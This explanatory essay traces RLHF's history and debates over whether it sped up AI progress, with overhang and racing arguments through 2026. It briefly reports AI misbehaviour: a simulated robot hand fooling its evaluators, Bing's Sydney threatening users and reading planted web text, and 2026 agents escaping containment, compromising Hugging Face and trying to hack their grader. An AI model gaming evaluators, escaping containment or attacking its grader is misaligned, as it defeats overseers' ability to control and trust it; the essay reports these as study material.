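4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers determine the predicted probability that a person will prefer A, which is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

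In the fourth step, the algorithm maximises the average of r(answer) − β × log(p_new/p_old). Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and p_old is the probability that the supervised model gave it. The subtracted term penalises the model for drifting from the supervised model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without such a penalty, the model tends to learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-word prediction, because RLHF had made the model worse at a few standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation.

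The method's main attraction is that people can often judge an answer more easily than they could write one. But the reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object, and they couldn't tell the difference.

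### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he considered starting with feedback from a computer program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would make a more compelling demonstration. Their 2017 paper used human feedback to train simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. That summer Christiano also tried a prototype with a language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

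Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in the same year, was more convinced that language models were the right thing to work on. He started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method on summarising text until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to products, which produced InstructGPT. Christiano had left OpenAI by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared.

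Meanwhile, John Schulman, who had pioneered the algorithm that InstructGPT used in its fourth step, was building the web-browsing model WebGPT. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls Schulman presenting this as alignment work, arguing that a model that could check its facts would be more honest. A former colleague says they told everyone involved at the time that this was a bad argument. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This account of WebGPT's role rests on recollection, but it is not disputed that ChatGPT built on InstructGPT's methods.

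### What RLHF was supposed to do for safety

Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people evaluate its actions and then train it to act in ways they would rate highly. He expected problems with this, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a model might behave well until it was in a position to do serious damage. He wanted to work on fixes, but before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems.

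Christiano therefore argues that somebody had to build the basic solution first. Few people will work on a problem that RLHF supposedly can't fix if nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. A working system also lets researchers test their predictions about how it will fail. More ambitious methods also reuse its parts. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, they help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Both need a reward learned from an overseer whose time is expensive.

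Sam Marks of Anthropic adds a reason from experimental practice in the discussion under *What just happened?*. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or the human labels alone produced the result.

Some of the expected benefits arrived. The project on summarising text measured how much results worsen when a model optimises too hard against its reward model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, said he was happy to see researchers anticipate such a failure and measure it. The more ambitious methods came much more slowly, and Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, they never came. Christiano says he expected debate to give interesting results with a model the size of Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thinks this is the best argument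 that RLHF research achieved little for safety, because researchers could have worked on something better suited to small models and left RLHF to others.

Ouyang and colleagues found mixed results when they compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. On tasks where answers should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was no less toxic without that instruction and much more toxic when told to be. It was also no less biased. During training, the contractors had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and the researchers thought that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when this could hurt someone. The first commercial version of RLHF thus made a model far more obedient and somewhat more truthful. Customers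 want both qualities, and a safe system arguably needs both, but they offer little protection against a customer with bad intentions.

### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was very confused by this. He thought ChatGPT was a huge success and RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3.

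Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. But Habryka was assuming that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms like Google and Microsoft. The extra $10 billion would then be 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that.

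If AI progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2–5% more money would bring an extra one to two and a half weeks of progress. The real gain is probably smaller, because good researchers and ideas are limited, so each extra dollar buys less. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he thought that never releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

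Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and so counted for three to five times as much. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks, so much of Habryka's estimate must come from that small chance and from further investment that the initial money attracted.

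These figures are about ChatGPT. The speed-up due to RLHF research can be calculated from them as W × r × c, where W is how long AI would have been delayed if ChatGPT had never been released, r is the share of ChatGPT's effect that depended on RLHF, and c is the share of RLHF's contribution that nobody else would have supplied.

| Quantity | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| W, delay without ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
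| r, share that depended on RLHF | small | at least half |
| W × r | a small part of 1–4 weeks | at least 4–8 weeks |
| c, share nobody else would have supplied | small | substantial |

In a footnote added much later, Christiano made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses agree, since 0.2–0.3% of four years is three or four days. They can't be compared directly with Habryka's four to eight weeks, because they cover only one person's contribution and include language-model work that had nothing to do with human feedback.

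All of the inputs are uncertain. One commenter argued that Habryka's total was too high, because for four big companies to invest $50 billion each in 2023, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of workforces of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for all four together was more realistic. This lower total would make the speed-up larger, since the same $10 billion would be a bigger share of it. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half in February 2023, after an analyst's note reported that no consumer product had ever grown so fast.

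Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT set off that boom, Habryka's guess of $10 billion was far too low. But demand this strong also makes it more likely that some other chatbot would have set off the boom soon afterwards. Christiano had suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long, which the later totals don't show. He and Habryka also thought that a count of weeks might miss a more important effect, that ChatGPT brought more people and companies into the field.

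### Whether the effects have to add up

Before he agreed to the 2–5%, Christiano had objected to Habryka's way of assigning credit. OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund the company, decisions by Google's leaders, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and the release of GPT-3 all affected AI investment too. If every such cause got credit on the scale of Habryka's estimate, Christiano said, they would together explain vastly more than 100% of the variation in AI investment.

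Habryka tried to show that his $10 billion figure was plausible. He guessed that investment could easily vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. For a total of $200–500 billion, that half comes to $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of it. He thought this share was about right for the most successful AI product so far.

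Christiano then pointed out a mistake in the argument, which he had made as well. Independent causes combine by adding their variances, not the sizes of their effects. Suppose that n independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Each contributes a variance of 10² = 100 (in billions of dollars, squared), so the total variance is 100n. If investment typically deviates from its average by $100 billion, the total variance is 10,000, which would take a hundred such causes to produce. Adding up the effects themselves would give only ten. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion therefore explains just 1% of the variance, so the long list of other causes is no reason to doubt Habryka's figure.

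Another commenter pointed out a different reason why counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. If a company would not exist without both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is everything the company achieved, and the two effects sum to twice that. Similarly, ChatGPT may have needed both agreeable answers and a free, simple web page to catch on, in which case removing either would have lost most of its effect. So Habryka could be right that at least half of the effect depended on RLHF, even if at least half also depended on how OpenAI presented the model.

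### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano stresses how ChatGPT was presented. He thinks it drew so much attention because it was the first OpenAI model designed to talk directly with the public, it was easy to try, and people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues, and that people would have noticed the improvement eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

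Against this, *What just happened?* quotes OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. In a bracketed note, Ngo adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If so, RLHF would have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size even compared with supervised fine-tuning, the obvious substitute. But in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, the small model beat a version of GPT-3 that had not been fine-tuned. Ngo's mistake is understandable, because the chart he refers to plots how often each model beats the large supervised one.

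| InstructGPT model | Opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | GPT-3 without fine-tuning | more than half the time |
| 175 billion | GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 85% |
| 175 billion | GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| 175 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| 175 billion | GPT-3 fine-tuned on a public dataset (FLAN) | 78% |

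The comparison with the supervised model, which was trained on contractors' answers, is the most relevant to Christiano's claim that imitation works "nearly as well". People chose the RLHF model almost three times out of four, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. But part of the advantage may come from extra data, because the supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts and the reward model from 33,000. A rival company with no interest in RLHF could have paid for more demonstrations.

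RLHF also took little computation compared with training the underlying model. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), on top of 4.9 for the supervised stage. Training GPT-3, the underlying model, had taken 3,640. In a paper that any competitor could read eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models for their customers' tasks.

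Beth Barnes, who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested to Ngo that the preference results were probably overfit, since the model had been trained to win the approval of the same people who then judged it. Ngo conceded that correcting for this might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure, but he still found it suspect that Christiano, a co-author of the paper, hadn't discussed the result in his retrospective. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for one kind of overfitting by recruiting new judges who had supplied no training data. These judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 people. It may still have learned to please people in general without being more correct, which would be a serious flaw in a safety technique but wouldn't have hurt sales. Casper and colleagues note that models trained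 with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong.

A closer test comes from two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences between them. One commenter found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in several small Turing tests, but noticed within a day that ChatGPT was much better at dialogue. However, text-davinci-003 may have differed from text-davinci-002 in other ways, such as its pretraining text.

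The question is also ambiguous, because the older model, text-davinci-002, learned from human ratings of AI outputs, and some researchers call that RLHF too. If "ChatGPT without RLHF" means a version without a reward model, text-davinci-002 is a fair guide to how it would have performed. If it means a version trained without any human ratings, the substitute would have been cruder, and neither man based his estimate on direct evidence about it.

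In February 2023 Microsoft gave its search engine Bing a chatbot that went by the name Sydney in some conversations and insulted and threatened several users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney on examples of conversation, without RLHF. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment and argued that Sydney was not a viable product. Ngo's essay presents Gwern's guess as fact.

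Even if the guess is right, other things could explain Sydney's behaviour. Sydney often repeated itself. One commenter had not seen this fault in text-davinci-002 or an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which had gone through reinforcement learning. This suggests that Sydney's supervised training was poor, which makes its behaviour weaker evidence of what good supervised training could achieve. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online for it to find. Habryka conceded that bad data might be the cause, but he offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

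One participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. This would explain both the modest gap between the two developer models and the debacle at Bing. It would also imply a higher value of r than Christiano's, because a company worried about its reputation decides whether to release a chatbot mainly by its worst answers.

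### Would somebody else have built it?

Christiano was always sure that someone would eventually use RLHF. He pointed in particular to Schulman, whose team he believed built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good on his own. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

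Habryka also noted how long the opportunity had gone unused. No company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger. He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that before ChatGPT Christiano had said that if RLHF were holding back commercial products, people who wanted to build products would already be working on it. That was a natural argument to make, but it seems to have been wrong.

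DeepMind's RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, also dates from 2022, but Irving led the project, so it isn't independent evidence that others would have come up with the idea. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had thought RLHF wouldn't work because "just using RL seemed too easy". After seeing the result, he concluded that a real chatbot needed it. So DeepMind, a well-funded rival with plenty of expertise in reinforcement learning, underrated the method until a safety researcher from OpenAI demonstrated it.

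*What just happened?* gives so little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done it because all three companies with chatbots of this kind in 2022 had safety-motivated people working on them. Each team could truthfully say that it made little difference, even if together they made a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI releases a chatbot today, that Anthropic would have released one three months later and DeepMind six months later, and that a company without any safety researchers would have needed two years. Chatbots then arrive three months later if only OpenAI's researchers stay away from them, but two years later if the safety researchers at all three companies do.

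The value of c therefore depends on whose choice we are examining. It is probably close to zero for one researcher deciding whether to join an existing RLHF team. It must be larger for the small group that worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, because Irving took the method to DeepMind and others took it to Anthropic. As a group, the people who worked on AI because they were worried about it may have a larger c still.

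Whatever its value, c applies to the benefits too. Habryka complained that people told him their RLHF research was important because it might not happen otherwise, but also defended it by saying that others would do it anyway. One of Ngo's commenters calls this habit "a kind of accounting fraud". If RLHF would have come along six months later without Christiano, he gave safety researchers only six more months to study it.

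Christiano's partial answer is that his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have worked on it once it did. If so, the early start gave safety researchers several years to learn from RLHF while the models were too weak to sell, and barely changed when chatbots became profitable. The argument is coherent and doesn't count the same event twice, but it works only if companies could have got RLHF running quickly once they needed it. OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. Christiano writes that the early language-model projects took about two and a half times as long as he had planned and required a lot of new infrastructure.

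He also thinks the strongest case that safety researchers did harm concerns their part in training large language models, and that his critics are wrong to focus on RLHF. GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, was much more capable than GPT-3, and without that improvement no amount of human feedback would have made ChatGPT a hit. Habryka likewise guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT did.

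### RLHF since ChatGPT

In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the best language models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. Developers have since changed most of its parts. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists several methods that learn from preferences in other ways. The best known, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Another needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Anthropic, meanwhile, had AI models make many of the judgements by assessing answers against written principles.

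By 2025 and 2026, the leading companies were also doing a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, which does not require a model of human preferences. Preferences, whether from people or from AI models standing in for them, still matter for tone, helpfulness, refusals and any task without an answer key. The companies publish too little about their newest models to show how much training on preferences contributes, but the form of RLHF used in the original ChatGPT is now at most one of several training stages.

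The newer methods don't show that RLHF was easy to replace in 2022. Direct preference optimisation appeared only in 2023, and its formula comes from the same model of pairwise choices that RLHF uses to fit its rewards. Anthropic's method keeps RLHF's structure and changes who judges the responses. If nobody had worked on RLHF, these methods might also have arrived later.

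## Whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk

Speeding up AI progress by four weeks does harm if people would have used those weeks to make AI safer, or if the hurry makes them less careful. It can also do good, for example by alarming governments sooner. So even if we knew exactly how many weeks sooner AI progress happened because of RLHF, we would not know whether RLHF made a catastrophe more likely.

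### What a week is worth

Faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research and lawmaking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would also let the public debate how to use the technology. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive. He writes that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

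If he is right, the harm from losing a week depends on which week it is. Suppose an early technique makes all later AI developments happen a week sooner. The period in which researchers can study nearly dangerous systems then starts and ends a week sooner, so it is just as long, and the lost week comes from the years before it. Christiano reasons this way in a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he argues that bringing "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was going on in 2018. This defence fails if the technique also attracts money that shortens every later stage, as ChatGPT's success may well have done.

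Amodei's view is also convenient for his company, which built its business in the years when he thinks a pause had no point. The view is mainly about technical research, and legislators could have started setting up a regulator in 2023 whether or not the models were worth studying.

Faster progress can also make companies less careful, especially when it comes from a popular product that attracts rivals. Two extra weeks of safety tests would use up little of a six-month lead but most of a three-week one. Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company,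 and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The main benefit people claim for an early shock like ChatGPT is that it draws public and government attention to AI. That attention may lead officials to write rules sooner, or to join the race. By 2026, Washington was paying attention. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes AI executives and researchers urging governments that year to restrain the whole field, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

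Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to come from people working with systems that are close to posing a risk. Such systems can actually exhibit reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) or deceptive alignment (behaving well only until it is safe to stop). In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their contained environment, compromised the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

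But faster progress brings forward both the systems researchers can learn from and the dangerous ones. Researchers gain only if the time between the two gets longer or they use it better. So the case for speed needs some reason to think that faster progress early on will lead to slower progress just before dangerous systems arrive.

### Christiano's overhang argument

Christiano offers such a reason, based on the idea of an overhang, which is unused potential for progress that people could exploit quickly later. He argues that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models and spending too little on them to find out what they could do. They would eventually have noticed their mistake, and progress would then have been faster and more abrupt.

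He would much rather the training run for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If spending stays low while methods improve, the first transformative system will be cheap. Suppose the most any company could raise for a single run is $100 billion. A company that built transformative AI with a $10 billion run could then scale up by another factor of ten, but one that built it with a $1 billion run could rush to scale up by a factor of a hundred, just as the systems become dangerous.

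On this view, weeks gained now are partly lost later. A push that puts AI ten weeks ahead of schedule today might bring the dangerous systems forward by only two. Christiano claims that such effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, which implies that avoiding it would still have added a little safety. The overhang therefore reduces the harm of a speed-up, but it would turn that harm into a benefit only if the later slowdown were larger than he says.

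He has a more general objection to slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. Doing so would certainly hurt taxpayers but would affect politics only indirectly. The analogy works well for the users of AI products, though someone who thinks the delay might prevent a catastrophe will accept much worse products in exchange.

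### The bottleneck of the gaps

Richard Ngo criticizes the overhang argument in *What just happened?*. He says the most basic model of progress is that things take time, so doing something earlier lets people do more later. On his view, an early push is harmless only if something else holds progress back afterwards, and in his experience people rarely said what that would be. They picked the input they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other input was the real constraint.

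Suppose AI progress needs both better algorithms and more chips. Speeding up one does little harm if the other is the bottleneck. This reasoning could be correct for either one, but a community that acts on it for both removes both limits. Ngo gives examples of safety-minded people defending more investment, wider understanding of AI, better ways to draw out what models can do, visas for AI researchers and a Europe-wide AI project. He calls the remaining constraint a "bottleneck of the gaps", because it is always whatever safety-minded people have not yet decided to work on.

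Ngo also says that early pushes compound, and points out that Christiano himself argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development. This objection is weaker than it sounds when the harm is counted in weeks. Suppose that AI capability grows at a rate that depends only on its current level, however steeply. A push that raises capability to where it would have been a week later then makes every later milestone arrive exactly one week sooner. The lead stays at a week even as the gap in capability widens. It shrinks if some other input, such as new chip factories, arrives on its own timetable, and grows if the push attracts extra investment. So compounding doesn't settle the matter, which depends largely on whether some input really does keep to its own timetable.

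Chips were the best candidate for a limit on the pace of AI progress, since factories take years to build. Ngo thinks this fallback argument is now very shaky. He quotes a comparison in which the capital spending of five technology companies exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. Safety-minded people have also helped to loosen the limit. Situational Awareness, the investment firm that Leopold Aschenbrenner named after his essay, put $400 million into breaking a bottleneck in chip production. Several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano according to Ngo, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this himself, but he argues that anyone who does can't also excuse earlier speed-ups by saying that hardware would set the pace.

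Recent evidence partly supports him. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving, plausibly because of AI, at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company said in a stock-market filing that it might imminently reach this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, thinks it already has.

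Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, more work raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Computing power could limit the second step, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Davidson observes that AI labour has already sped up research about twofold without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

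A shortage of computing power might also matter because some techniques bring large gains only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies could no longer get such gains by training at ever larger scales. But Davidson concludes that this would probably slow progress only slightly, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

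Hardware may still slow progress, but nobody can count on it, which badly weakens the version of the overhang argument that relies on chips. Christiano's argument about RLHF also relies on people underestimating AI, and that part doesn't depend in the same way on what limits progress later. If investors and governments had discovered the power of language models in 2026 instead of 2022, they might well have reacted more abruptly. Ngo's complaint that the argument can't be tested applies here too. Using up an overhang was supposed to slow later growth, and spending has soared since ChatGPT, but a defender can always say that it would have soared even faster if the overhang had remained.

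Ngo has shown that anyone who uses the overhang argument to defend speeding up AI progress should have to name an input that will still be scarce later, and explain why their own colleagues won't supply it. He has not refuted the argument in every case, but few of the people who use it this way seem to have met that requirement.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much these disagreements matter. The net reduction in the probability of a catastrophe is

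B − hT

where B is the direct safety benefit of a project, T is the number of weeks by which it speeds up AI, and h is the risk that each of those weeks adds. If earlier attention and a smaller overhang outweigh the lost time and the racing, h is negative. The values of T below span most of the range in the argument about RLHF and ChatGPT. The values of B and h are invented, and the example is only illustrative.

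| Direct benefit B (percentage points) | Weeks of speed-up T | Added risk per week h (percentage points) | Net reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.002 | +0.009 |
| 0.010 | 4 | 0.002 | +0.002 |
| 0.010 | 5 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.010 | 8 | 0.002 | −0.006 |
| 0.010 | 8 | −0.001 | +0.018 |

A benefit of 0.010 percentage points means one chance in ten thousand of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. With h at 0.002, the project breaks even at a speed-up of B/h = 5 weeks. Someone who expects a speed-up of a few days will think the project good, while someone who expects eight weeks will think it bad, even though they agree about everything else. If h is negative, the speed-up lowers the risk and adds to the project's benefit. Whether a team can act sensibly on a range from −0.006 to +0.018 is a further question for decision theory.

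The sign of h is hard to establish because h is the difference between two large effects, and a modest change in the estimate of either one can reverse it. Suppose that lost time and racing add 0.010 points of risk per week, while attention, better research and a smaller overhang remove 0.008. Then h is 0.002. If the good effects remove 0.011 instead, which nobody's evidence could rule out, h is −0.001, the value in the last row.

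The size of h is no better known. If an extra year of preparation would remove a third (5 percentage points) of the 15% risk that Christiano sees over three years, each extra week would reduce the risk by about 0.1 points. This is about fifty times the figure in the table, and the project would break even at less than a day of speed-up. But this estimate applies to a week during the critical period. Losing a week from 2018 might make almost no difference, and T alone doesn't show which weeks a project takes away.

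People can also misuse the formula, deliberately or by mistake, by counting the same benefit twice. If RLHF gave researchers realistic failures to study, that benefit can be counted in B or as a reduction in h, but not both.

### Racing in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent evidence fits the idea that faster progress makes companies less cautious. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. No company scored above a C+, but several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry,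 which might have affected the grades. Their views matter less for the finding about pledges, since anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

Anthropic ranked first in the index but still loosened its pledge, which fits poorly with Amodei's idea of a "race to the top." His stories about recruits may well be true, but a company gives up little by copying a practice that helps it hire, whereas a promise to stop training could make it lose the lead.

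Some people who have worked at the leading AI companies describe the race the same way. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI did pause the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a company in the race has been able to act cautiously, at least for a while, but doing so put it at a disadvantage.

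None of this evidence isolates the effect of safety work. The pledges weakened while investment, revenue, Chinese competition and American politics were all changing, and there is no comparison group of AI companies that developed without safety researchers. Blaming RLHF for the retreat requires knowing how much milder the rivalry would have been if RLHF had arrived later, which is the earlier argument about T. The pledges were themselves a product of safety work, so their weakening partly reduces the benefit B as well as increasing the harm h.

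Another problem with the spending figures is that they can support either a positive or a negative h, depending on which mechanism one already believes in. Companies that spend more than the oil and gas industry are competing hard, and the money speeds everything up. But they have also used up some of the room for a sudden increase, as Christiano wanted.

### A sudden jump in pretraining

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives a rare view of OpenAI's progress over several years. It reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, its loss, or log-perplexity, is −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ. A lower loss means better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice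 among four equally likely continuations.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

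Safety researchers and legislators may have lost less time than the break seems to imply. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have fixed its problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had for a series of bigger runs. The dates are consistent with this, since a large run takes perhaps three or four months, and five or six passed between that model and the later one.

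If gw is right, OpenAI accidentally produced a small overhang. Pretraining stalled, improvements accumulated, and the catch-up was abrupt, much as Christiano said it would be. But the stall didn't hold back AI as a whole. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A deliberate attempt to hold back one input might also create an overhang without slowing AI as a whole.

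The measurements could also mislead. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Broader measures of capability are hard to interpret too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. These changes came within a few months of one another, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered. One of Epoch AI's indexes, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

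If it is this hard to say what sped up one company's own models, we are unlikely to detect a speedup of a few weeks from safety research in the same curves. The curves are evidence about how short timelines have become, and perhaps about whether overhangs exist.

### Attempts to agree on a limit

Pachocki released the figures because he wants AI companies to use perplexity as a common measure for pacing their work. Each company would commit not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a milestone. He accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and that a company be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards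 before crossing each threshold. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

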